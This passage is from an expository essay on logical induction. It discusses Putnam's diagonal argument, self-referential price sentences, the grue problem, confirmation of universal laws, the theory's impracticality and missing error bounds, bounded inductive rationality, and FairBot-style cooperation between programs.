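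A reasoner like this can be unsure whether Einstein's equations imply the shift in Mercury's orbit, and can become surer by calculating. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey speculated in 1983 that a solution to logical omniscience would also help with the problem of old evidence. Logical induction meets the obvious precondition, since it treats a newly proved implication as new information. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether the prices give a new theory the right amount of credit for old facts.

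### Why Putnam's proof still holds

Logical inductors can also forecast the lamp. Add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that do not appear in the axioms, and let b_n mean that the nth flash is red. Each string of flashes can then be described by a sentence with a limiting price. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's prior. A forecaster that uses these prices therefore learns every computable pattern, and its total loss exceeds that of Solomonoff's prior by at most a constant. Solomonoff's prior does not dominate the limiting prices. It may also add up to less than 1, while the limiting prices add up to exactly 1.

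This is consistent with Putnam's proof because the limiting prices are only limit-computable, even though each day's prices are computable.

Suppose a forecaster uses the prices on day n to predict the nth flash from the earlier ones. This rule is computable, so Putnam's construction produces a computable string on which the rule never gives the right symbol a probability above 1/2. The limiting prices do learn this string, but for each flash, the prices may take much longer than n days to reflect what the string's program prints, which is too late for the forecast. So in practice, the dominance theorem leaves a forecaster in much the same position as Solomonoff's theory did.

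The daily prices are more useful. Suppose the deductive process also reports the flashes, perhaps long after they happen. If a program can generate the pattern in polynomial time, the price on day n of the right colour for the nth flash approaches 1 as n grows. This holds for alternating colours and for Putnam's prime-number pattern. Carnap had tried to answer Putnam's objection by considering only laws of finite span. Limiting computing time serves the same purpose but admits far more patterns, and it is easier to defend for a reasoner who has to finish a calculation before acting on it.

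### A sentence about its own price

Putnam's string depends on the forecasts it defeats. A sentence of arithmetic can depend on its own price in the same way, because arithmetic can describe the program that sets the prices. For each day n, let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2".

| Price on day n | χ_n is | A share is worth | Profitable trade |
|---|---|---|---|
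| 0.40 | True | $1 | Buy, and gain 60 cents |
| 0.499 | True | $1 | Buy, and gain about 50 cents |
| 0.50 | False | $0 | Sell, and gain 50 cents |
| 0.60 | False | $0 | Sell, and gain 60 cents |

Every price is wrong, so a trader that could buy below 1/2 and sell at 1/2 or above would always win. The continuity rule excludes this trader. A permitted trader might buy one share at 0.49, sell one at 0.51 and change its order gradually in between, so it orders nothing at 0.50. The price of χ_n on day n converges to 1/2 and stays so close that no efficient trader can profit from knowing which side it is on. If the sentence mentions 0.8 instead of 1/2, the price converges to 0.8, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

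Putnam's result still holds. The truth of χ_n is computable, since a program can work out the price and compare it with 1/2, yet the day-n prices never come to reflect the pattern. Under the logarithmic scoring used earlier, their loss is about one point per sentence, indefinitely. After day n, the price of χ_n moves to 0 or 1, because the answer can then be calculated.

The continuity rule also explains how a logical inductor can be calibrated despite Oakes's proof. Oakes selects the days on which the forecast is at most 1/2. A similar selection here would be the days with prices below 1/2, on which χ_n is always true. The calibration theorem allows only selections that change gradually with the price, and these can't separate 0.499999 from 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices. This limit is natural for any physical trader,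 but a trader who could read the prices more precisely could still beat the inductor.

For ordinary sentences, the market's current prices agree with its expectations of later prices. If a rise next month were efficiently predictable, traders would buy now and the price would rise today. The theorem on self-trust makes an exception for sentences like χ_n, because a later price of exactly 1/2 would imply that the sentence is false.

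### Grue again, and prices that anyone can change

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems hold for every logical inductor, but they don't determine a single set of probabilities. Suppose "b_n" means that the nth flash of a lamp is red rather than green. If we take any inductor and exchange "b_n" with "not b_n" in all its sentences for every n above 100, the result is another logical inductor, because these symbols don't appear in the axioms and a trader can make the same exchange efficiently. If the original gives red a limiting probability of 0.99 for the next flash after a hundred red ones, the altered inductor gives green 0.99. This is Goodman's "grue" problem, and no proof will settle the disagreement, because the axioms don't imply anything about the lamp's colour.

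All logical inductors agree in the limit on sentences that the axioms prove or refute. For any other sentence, an inductor's price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This limit is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a positive constant. Because C depends on the inductor and may be tiny, the bound rules out certainty but allows almost any other limiting price.

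The designer's choices include the order and weights of the traders, the deductive process and the definition of efficiency. Efficiency is defined as polynomial time for convenience. If traders had only about n² steps, the market could run faster, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

The logical induction criterion places no restriction on prices in the first thousand or million days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero. Carnap had objected that Reichenbach's defence of induction also left the short run unrestricted. A particular algorithm does give particular prices, but the criterion offers no reason to prefer them to those of another logical inductor.

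### Laws about all numbers

Logical inductors avoid Carnap's zero probability for universal laws, but they do not fully confirm such laws either. If we number the ravens 1, 2, 3 and so on, and condition the inductor on one more black raven each day, its probability that the next raven is black approaches 1. Its probability that every raven is black converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because no list of instances proves the law. The axioms of arithmetic cannot exclude "non-standard" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones, and in some consistent worlds a raven with such a number is white.

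The consistency of Peano arithmetic gives a mathematical example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1, but the price of "no contradiction has a proof of any length" stays below 1 forever. A mathematician may find this too cautious, since the instances give ample evidence.

The gap is unavoidable for any method that a program can approximate. Sawin and Demski proved that no such method can satisfy Gaifman's condition, keep open every possibility that has not been refuted, and meet even a weak form of coherence all at once. Hutter and his colleagues kept Gaifman's condition and gave up computable approximation. Logical induction is computable but does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. That tradeoff seems right for a theory of reasoners with limited time, though it means that observing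 every instance of a law never makes it certain.

### Running time and missing error rates

The algorithm is too slow to be practical. To test a single list of prices for 30 sentences, it may have to check 2^30 (about a billion) combinations of true and false, and it may have to test a huge number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and compared its role to that of Solomonoff's theory.

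The second problem is that nobody can know in general how long to wait, and faster computers would not remove it. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one on which the price is below the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the other search eventually succeeds. This would give us a general procedure for deciding what the axioms prove, and no such procedure exists.

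The theorems about day-n prices have the same weakness. They guarantee that the price of the nth sentence will be close to the right value from some day onwards, but that day may be the tenth or too far off to matter in practice. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises the theory on these grounds, noting that it gives no useful estimates of how much computation a task requires and no upper limits on what a reasoner with given resources can do. This is a fair objection to using the theory for prediction, since an engineer would want to know both.

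*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects more generally that limit-computable probabilities are as useless to finite beings as probabilities that arithmetic cannot define. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually have some idea of how fast the errors shrink. The objection applies fully to a logical inductor's limiting prices, but less to its daily prices, which a program can calculate exactly and which approach the right values on every efficiently generated list of theorems. Still, there is no guarantee that today's price for a particular conjecture is accurate.

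The paper suggests that future work might use "impossible worlds", in which the sentences need not all be consistent. Logical induction already does something close to this. Its plausible worlds follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but may contain arithmetic errors that the deductive process has not yet ruled out.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to all sentences, but it cannot decide which calculation to do next or how to act. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a theory of decisions that also does not assume logical omniscience. They point out that this assumption is unrealistic and can lead to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. This commonly happens in games, where the other players try to predict what the agent will do.

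In their theory, a hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the reward for following them. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that deliver the high rewards they predict. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents for certain or bet $1 on a digit of π that it has no time to calculate. If one hypothesis predicts an average of 80 cents from the bets it recommends, and this proves correct whenever the agent tests it, the agent can't keep taking the 50 cents. The agent does not need a probability for every sentence about π, or to know why the hypothesis works.

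Requiring endless testing would also prevent the failure of AIXI with a dogmatic prior. But like asymptotically optimal agents, an agent that keeps testing will eventually try even an action that leads to permanent ruin. The theory is therefore better suited to repeated decisions from which the agent can recover than to irreversible ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem that describes the strategies to which several such agents can converge when they play one another. In game theory, a folk theorem is a result about which outcomes repeated play can sustain. These theorems typically allow many outcomes, some much better for everyone than others, so the players' rationality does not by itself determine how well they will do.

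*Math for AI safety* (2026) presented logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that can read one another's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Versions with limited time must find the proof within that time, and they treat all unproved claims alike, whether almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Logical induction's prices on unproved sentences would distinguish between these claims. A program would still need a rule for how high a price justifies cooperation, and some assurance that the price is already reliable on the day it has to choose.
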